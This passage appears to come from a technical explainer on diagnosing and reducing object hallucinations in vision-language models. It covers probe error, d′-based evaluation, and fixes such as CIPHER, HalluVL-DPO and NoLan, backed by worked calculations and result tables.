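| Readable at the last position | 24 | Language model |
| Conflicting results | 12 | Undetermined |

In 8 of the 12 undetermined cases, the neutral wordings produced both right and wrong answers. In the other 4, the encoder probe failed but a later readout found the detail. Any detail present later must have come through the encoder, so either the first probe missed it or the later readout was right by luck. Assigning these 12 errors to the other groups would make the diagnosis look more certain than it is.

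The training-data and language-model fixes may both change the language model's weights, but they teach different things. The 21 errors require training the model to find a detail, and the 24 require training it to rely on a detail it has already found. A model may fail to find a detail because it has no word for it. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match shapes, faces and parts of objects much better when they can name what they are matching. Fine-tuning on the matching task itself generalized well, without help from language priors. If the training questions give away their own answers, rewriting them may also help, as Ben-Levi and colleagues propose.

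A useful check that needs no probe is to compare a model's scores on the image and text versions of a task. *A failure of Imagination* limits its main analysis to models that do better on the image version, because this indicates that the encoder supplied the features the task needs. LLaVA did not do better on the image version, so its errors on that task would be poor evidence that its language model is at fault.

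Each error appears in only one row, although it may have several causes. Fixing one cause can expose another, so the developer should repeat the tests on the remaining errors after each fix.

### How probe error changes the totals

The neutral wordings left 70 errors in which the model was wrong every time. The encoder probe was right on 50 of these and wrong on 20. But a probe can miss a detail that is there, or guess correctly when it isn't. Let s be the probe's accuracy when the encoder captured the detail, and g its accuracy when the encoder did not:

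errors in which the encoder captured the detail = (50 − 70g) / (s − g)

| Probe | s | g | Errors in which the encoder lost the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Good, two possible answers | 90% | 50% | about 33 |
| Good, four possible answers | 90% | 25% | 20 |
| Weak, many possible answers | 75% | 5% | about 4 |

The same probe results could therefore mean that the encoder lost the detail in 4 errors or in 33. A new encoder would be a waste of money in the first case but might be the best investment in the second. Even a probe that gets the total right can still misclassify individual errors. The third probe labels 5 of the 50 captured details as lost and 5 of the 20 lost details as captured, so 10 of the 70 errors are in the wrong group.

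The developer can estimate g by covering the detail in some test images. To estimate s, they can use images that the model gets right only when the detail is visible. These images may be easier than the ones on which it hallucinates, which would make the estimate of s too high and exaggerate the encoder's share. Zhang's blur probes, for example, did worse on the images to which the model was insensitive.

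### Judging a fix

A model that always says "no" gets a perfect score on a test that only includes absent objects. Adding present objects helps, but accuracy can still be misleading. Suppose a fix changes a model's answers to 200 questions as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for 100 present objects | 95 | 80 |
| "Yes" for 100 absent objects | 40 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 82.5% |
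| d′ | 1.90 | 1.88 |

Hallucinations have fallen by more than 60% and accuracy has risen, but only because the model has become more reluctant to say "yes". Its ability to tell present objects from absent ones, measured by d′, has barely changed. Whether the fix helps depends on how often people ask about objects that are present. If 900 of every 1,000 questions are about present objects, the fix raises the number of wrong answers from 85 (45 missed objects and 40 hallucinated ones) to 195 (180 missed and 15 hallucinated).

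A fair evaluation needs several kinds of test, since each can reveal a different side effect.

| What to include | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images as well as altered ones | The model no longer uses priors that are usually right |
| Present objects as well as absent ones | The model says "no" more often |
| Counts, small text and positions | The fix helps only with whole objects |
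| General benchmarks | Training has damaged other abilities |
| Questions in which the user's premise is true | The model rejects correct statements |

For descriptions, the evaluation should also record their length and the share of objects in the image that they mention, because shorter descriptions have fewer chances to include mistakes. The original and fixed models should use the same decoding method, for reasons shown by the results of one decoding fix below.

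### Retraining the encoder or the projector

Jing and colleagues tried remedies for each part of LLaVA-1.5 7B that they had blamed. To improve CLIP, they had GPT-4 add absent objects to correct captions or remove real ones, then trained CLIP to prefer the correct caption by a fixed margin:

margin loss = max(0, margin − similarity to the correct caption + similarity to the false caption)

If the margin is 0.05 and the similarities are 0.30 for the correct caption and 0.28 for the other, the loss is 0.03. The loss reaches zero once the correct caption scores at least 0.05 higher, so CLIP has to encode the details that distinguish the two captions. The team then retrained LLaVA with the new encoder.

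A second fix changed the instruction data but not CLIP. The researchers drew boxes around parts of each image and trained LLaVA to describe what was in them, using known attributes and relations. A third added a short training stage that made the projector's output more similar to the word vectors of the matching caption. This stage took 12 minutes, compared with 24 hours for instruction tuning.

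The table gives the accuracy of each version. The first two tests use objects that are plausible but absent from the image, and the last requires knowledge of people, buildings and other named things.

| Test | Original | Retrained CLIP | Region captions | Projector alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, POPE | 85.13 | 85.87 | 85.53 | 84.57 |
| Objects, POPE-NoCaps | 74.77 | 75.77 | 76.50 | 75.13 |
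| Attributes | 64.67 | 67.67 | 69.01 | 64.26 |
| Relations | 67.57 | 67.00 | 69.75 | 69.60 |
| Named things | 78.39 | 77.60 | 76.47 | 83.94 |

Most of the gains on object questions are under two points, and V-GIFT's experiments suggest that chance variation between training runs can change a model's POPE score by up to half a point. The improvements on attributes are more convincing. The region captions did better than the retrained CLIP on both attributes and relations, although Jing and colleagues had traced much of the problem to CLIP. The original encoder must therefore have captured some detail that LLaVA had not learned to use.

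Projector alignment had little effect on object errors and slightly worsened attribute errors. Combining the alignment objective with LLaVA's usual projector training lowered attribute accuracy to 60.95%. These results weaken the idea that a mismatch between image vectors and word vectors is a major cause of hallucination. Alignment did help with named things, perhaps by making it easier for the language model to connect an image with facts it had learned from text.

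### Removing directions linked to false objects

*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIPHER, a method that changes a model's internal vectors without retraining the model.

1. Take 5,000 photographs with captions and have GPT-3.5 add plausible but absent objects to the captions.
2. Have an image generator partly redraw each photograph to match the false caption, for instance by adding grapes. Five versions of each give 25,000 edited images.
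3. Run the model on the original and the edited images, each time with the original caption, and subtract the internal vectors.
4. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences.
5. Remove those directions whenever the model generates a word:

new vector = h − Σ (h · v_j) v_j

Here h is the internal vector and each v_j is one of the directions, with length 1. If h is (3, 4) and the only direction is (0, 1), the new vector is (3, 0).

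CIPHER picks words by beam search, which compares several possible continuations, so ordinary beam search is the fairest baseline. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention an object not in the image.

| Model | Beam search | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.50 | 13.05 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.10 | 18.48 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 20.30 | 13.60 |

Nullu, a similar method that finds its directions by altering captions instead of images, reached 15.20% on LLaVA-1.5. BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches human captions, stayed about the same with CIPHER. But a description can leave out a real object with little effect on BLEU, so CIPHER could still have made the model more cautious.

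Dastmalchi and colleagues describe their target as "vision-induced" hallucination, but CIPHER acts on the upper half of the language model, from layer 16 to layer 32, so it can't restore a detail that the encoder lost. The directions it uses also may not represent hallucination. A photograph edited to include grapes does show grapes, so the difference between the two runs could reflect the new object, its conflict with the caption, or traces of the editing. The method clearly reduces false objects, but this doesn't show that they came from the encoder.

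### Training a model to prefer grounded answers

For errors in which the language model has the evidence but doesn't use it, developers can change the model's vectors, disable particular attention heads or retrain the model. Steering gained at most 3.8 points in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' tests, and disabling heads worked well for false counts in the prompt. Khayatan and colleagues chose retraining. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same question about an image. One answer fits the image and the other contains a hallucination, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second:

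loss = −w log σ(0.1 × [change in log p(grounded answer) − change in log p(hallucinated answer)])

The changes are relative to the model before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight w is 1, 2 or 3 and is larger when the two answers clearly differ in how well they fit the image. A simpler version of the method leaves out the weight.

The researchers trained only the language model, on about 20,000 examples with generated images. They produced many of the answers by giving the model correct or incorrect hints about what an image contained. In some early pairs of descriptions, one answer tended to be longer, which could have taught the model to prefer a certain length. They therefore added pairs of similar length.

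The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training without the weights. CP-Bench is a separate test that includes questions with true premises.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| False premise rejected, HalluScope | 5.85 → 83.54 | 57.96 → 80.40 |
| Plausible absent object | 58.50 → 76.50 | 85.33 → 83.25 |
| Present object | 94.85 → 87.35 | 93.32 → 93.40 |
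| False premise rejected, CP-Bench | 0.54 → 71.22 | 19.19 → 63.38 |
| True premise accepted, CP-Bench | 100 → 75.54 | 87.97 → 75.27 |

LLaVA gained 18 points on plausible absent objects but recognized fewer present objects. Its d′ on these two tests rose only from 1.85 to 1.87, so nearly all of the gain came from answering "no" more often. Obliviate had a similar effect on questions about covered objects.

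The results for premises are better, because both models became better at telling true premises from false ones. LLaVA's average accuracy on true and false premises in CP-Bench rose from 50.3% to 73.4%, and Qwen2-VL's from 53.6% to 69.3%. If the models had only become more likely to reject premises, these averages would have stayed near 50%. However, both now rejected about a quarter of the true premises. HalluScope's premise test wouldn't detect these errors, because all its premises are false.

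The effect on general ability also depended on the model. On MM-Vet, which tests a mix of visual skills, LLaVA's score fell from 38 to 34.5, while Qwen2-VL's rose from 64.6 to 65.7. LLaVA's score on a set of science questions fell by almost three points.

### Subtracting the language prior

NoLan needs no training. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, compare the model's word scores with and without the image, then adjust them:

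adjusted score = score with image + α × (score with image − score without image)

This is a form of contrastive decoding, which favours words that score higher with one input than with another. If α is 1, the adjusted score is twice the score with the image, minus the score without it.

In the earlier example, the yes-bias is 3 and the visual evidence for a lamp that isn't in the photograph is −2. "Yes" therefore leads "no" by 1 with the image, and by 3 without it, because only the bias remains. The adjusted lead is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the answer becomes "no". For a dog that is in the photograph, with evidence of +2, the lead with the image is 5 and the adjusted lead is 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, so the answer is still "yes".

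The same subtraction can remove a correct prior. Suppose a photograph shows a yellow banana in orange light. "Yellow" scores 9 and "orange" scores 8 with the image, and they score 8 and 3 without it. The adjusted scores are 10 and 13, so the answer changes from "yellow" to "orange", which is wrong.

A second version, NoLan-Plus, raises α when the image makes less difference to the model's probabilities. In practice, α varies little. With the average differences that Ren and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 7B, it would be about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for correct ones.

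The table shows LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on three sets of POPE questions, which differ in how the absent objects were chosen. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) contrasts the model's scores for an image with its scores for a distorted copy. The last row comes from the unmodified LLaVA in Jing and colleagues' study.

| Method | Random | Common | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, words picked partly at random | 83.29 | 81.88 | 78.96 |
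| VCD | 87.73 | 85.38 | 80.88 |
| NoLan-Plus | 87.11 | 85.81 | 83.83 |
| LLaVA in Jing and colleagues' tests | 87.42 | 86.63 | 85.13 |

NoLan-Plus gained 4 to 5 points over its own baseline but did no better than the unmodified LLaVA in the other study. The two set-ups may differ in several ways, but the method of picking words could explain much of the gap between the baselines. Suppose the correct answer is "no", a model gives "no" 70% and "yes" 30%, and the text-only scores for the two words are equal. With α at 1, NoLan squares the odds, which changes the probabilities to about 84% and 16%. A model that picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities would then make about half as many mistakes, although its preferred answer hasn't changed. Always picking the most likely word would have avoided these mistakes without NoLan.

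VCD's results support this explanation. In Khayatan and colleagues' tests, where the baseline always picked the most likely word, VCD lowered LLaVA's POPE accuracy from 87.55% to 84.64%. However, NoLan may help a lot when a question's wording produces a strong bias. With one question template, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 64.9% to 86.7%.

The benefits also vary with the task. On MME, a benchmark that scores several visual skills, NoLan-Plus raised the colour score of another model, InstructBLIP, from 97.33 to 138.33 but lowered its counting score from 75.33 to 65.00.

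Ren and colleagues justify the method with two tests that they take as evidence against a fault in the encoder. In the first, they compared CLIP's image vector with the phrase "A photo of a [object]" for questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. CLIP was right about whether the object was present 83.01% of the time. But CLIP's published precision (83.71%) and recall (98.33%) imply that about 82 of every 100 LLaVA errors were real objects it had missed, and only about 18 were objects it had invented. CLIP was right about roughly 3 of those 18. For hallucinations, then, this test suggests a fault in the encoder, or at least in CLIP's way of matching images with text.

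In the second test, removing the image changed the model's probabilities less when its answer was wrong than when it was right. Either a strong prior or a weak visual signal would have this effect. NoLan can be a useful fix even if its success doesn't identify the cause.

### Which component to train

*Hidden in plain sight* compares the effects of tuning the encoder, the projector and the language model separately. It tunes each one on 5,000 examples per visual task, with the same number of adjustable parameters (16.7 million). Tuning the language model raised accuracy the most on most tasks, though the gain was smaller for finding the odd one out among 3D objects.

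They also checked how far the models favoured particular answer letters:

distance = ½ × Σ |share of the model's answers − share of correct answers|

The sum is over the letters. If each of four letters is correct 25% of the time, but a model picks A 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the distance is 0.45.

| Task | Untuned | Encoder tuned | Projector tuned | Language model tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
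| Same part of two objects | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.078 |
| Same point in two views | 0.494 | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.121 |
| Parts with the same function | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.391 | 0.190 |
| Nearer object | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.040 | 0.103 |
| Art style | 0.259 | 0.474 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| Odd one out | 0.386 | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.069 |

Tuning the language model brought the proportions of answer letters closest to the correct ones on every task except judging which object was nearer, where the untuned model was already close. It also increased attention to the marked points in the images, which tuning the other components did not do consistently. The researchers present this training as a way to locate failures, not as a general remedy. None of the tasks measures hallucination directly.

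Giving each component the same number of parameters doesn't give each an equal chance to improve. 16.7 million parameters cover the whole projector, but only roughly 5% of the encoder and about 0.2% of the 7-billion-parameter language model. The language model also receives the question, so it can learn which image tokens matter for a particular task, whereas the encoder can only produce features that are more useful in general.

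A language model can also make up for a weakness in the encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, using parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. In LLaVA and similar models, they blocked attention between the grid squares containing the part and the rest of the image, then used the logit lens to check how highly the part's name ranked at those squares.

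Blocking attention only in the language model had little effect, so the CLIP encoder had normally identified the part already. Blocking it in both made most parts much harder to identify. When the researchers blocked it only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss by using the rest of the image. A fix to the language model could therefore correct some errors that began in the encoder, so the success of such a fix wouldn't show that the language model had caused them.

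This compensation has limits. The language model still had good evidence from the surrounding squares, which were intact, but it couldn't have recovered a number plate that the encoder had lost entirely. In *Hidden in plain sight*, when InternVL's vision features were too weak for a task, the full model failed too. Using context may also cause hallucinations, because a model that infers a tail from the rest of a cat could report a tail on a cat that has none.

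Damage in the encoder can also have a cause elsewhere. *VIVAS* (2026) argues that models trained only to produce text tend to discard visual detail that the text doesn't require. It proposes adding visual targets to pretraining and training all three components together. If this is right, a probe would find the loss in the encoder, but a new encoder trained with the same objective could lose the same detail.

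### Fixing errors in a closed model

A user of a closed model can change only the prompt and the image, then observe the output. This is enough for several useful tests.

| Change | Result | What it suggests | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | The answer becomes correct | The original wording contributed | Use the neutral wording |
| Enlarged crop | The answer becomes correct | The detail was too small, or the context misled the model | Send a crop with the full image |
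| No image | The model gives the same wrong answer | The answer may come from a prior | Check the answer with altered images |
| Accurate written description instead of the image | The answer becomes correct | The model can use the fact as text | Add output from a separate tool that detects objects or reads text |

Cropping changes both the size of the detail and its surroundings. To separate these effects, the user can also test the crop at its original scale, with plain grey filling the rest of the image. If the model then answers correctly, the surroundings were probably the problem. If it answers correctly only when the crop is enlarged, the problem was probably the detail's size.

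The four question types in Khayatan and colleagues' HalluScope also work with any model that accepts images. Adding a question that correctly assumes an object is in the image would show whether the model also rejects true premises.

Altered images take more effort. He and colleagues kept only 502 of 2,000 machine-edited images after people checked whether each edit was correct, looked plausible and fitted the scene. Users can also borrow the team's unanswerable questions, but a model that always declines to answer will seem reliable unless the test includes answerable questions too.

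None of these tests can distinguish an encoder fault from a projector fault. A correct answer based on a written description doesn't rule out a fault in the language model, since reading a stated fact is easier than finding it in an image.

Suppose the developer's 100 hallucinations had come from a closed model. Neutral wording would still correct 22, and enlarged crops might correct another 10. The user wouldn't know which part of the model caused the remaining 68, but could still reduce them by checking important answers with a second tool.
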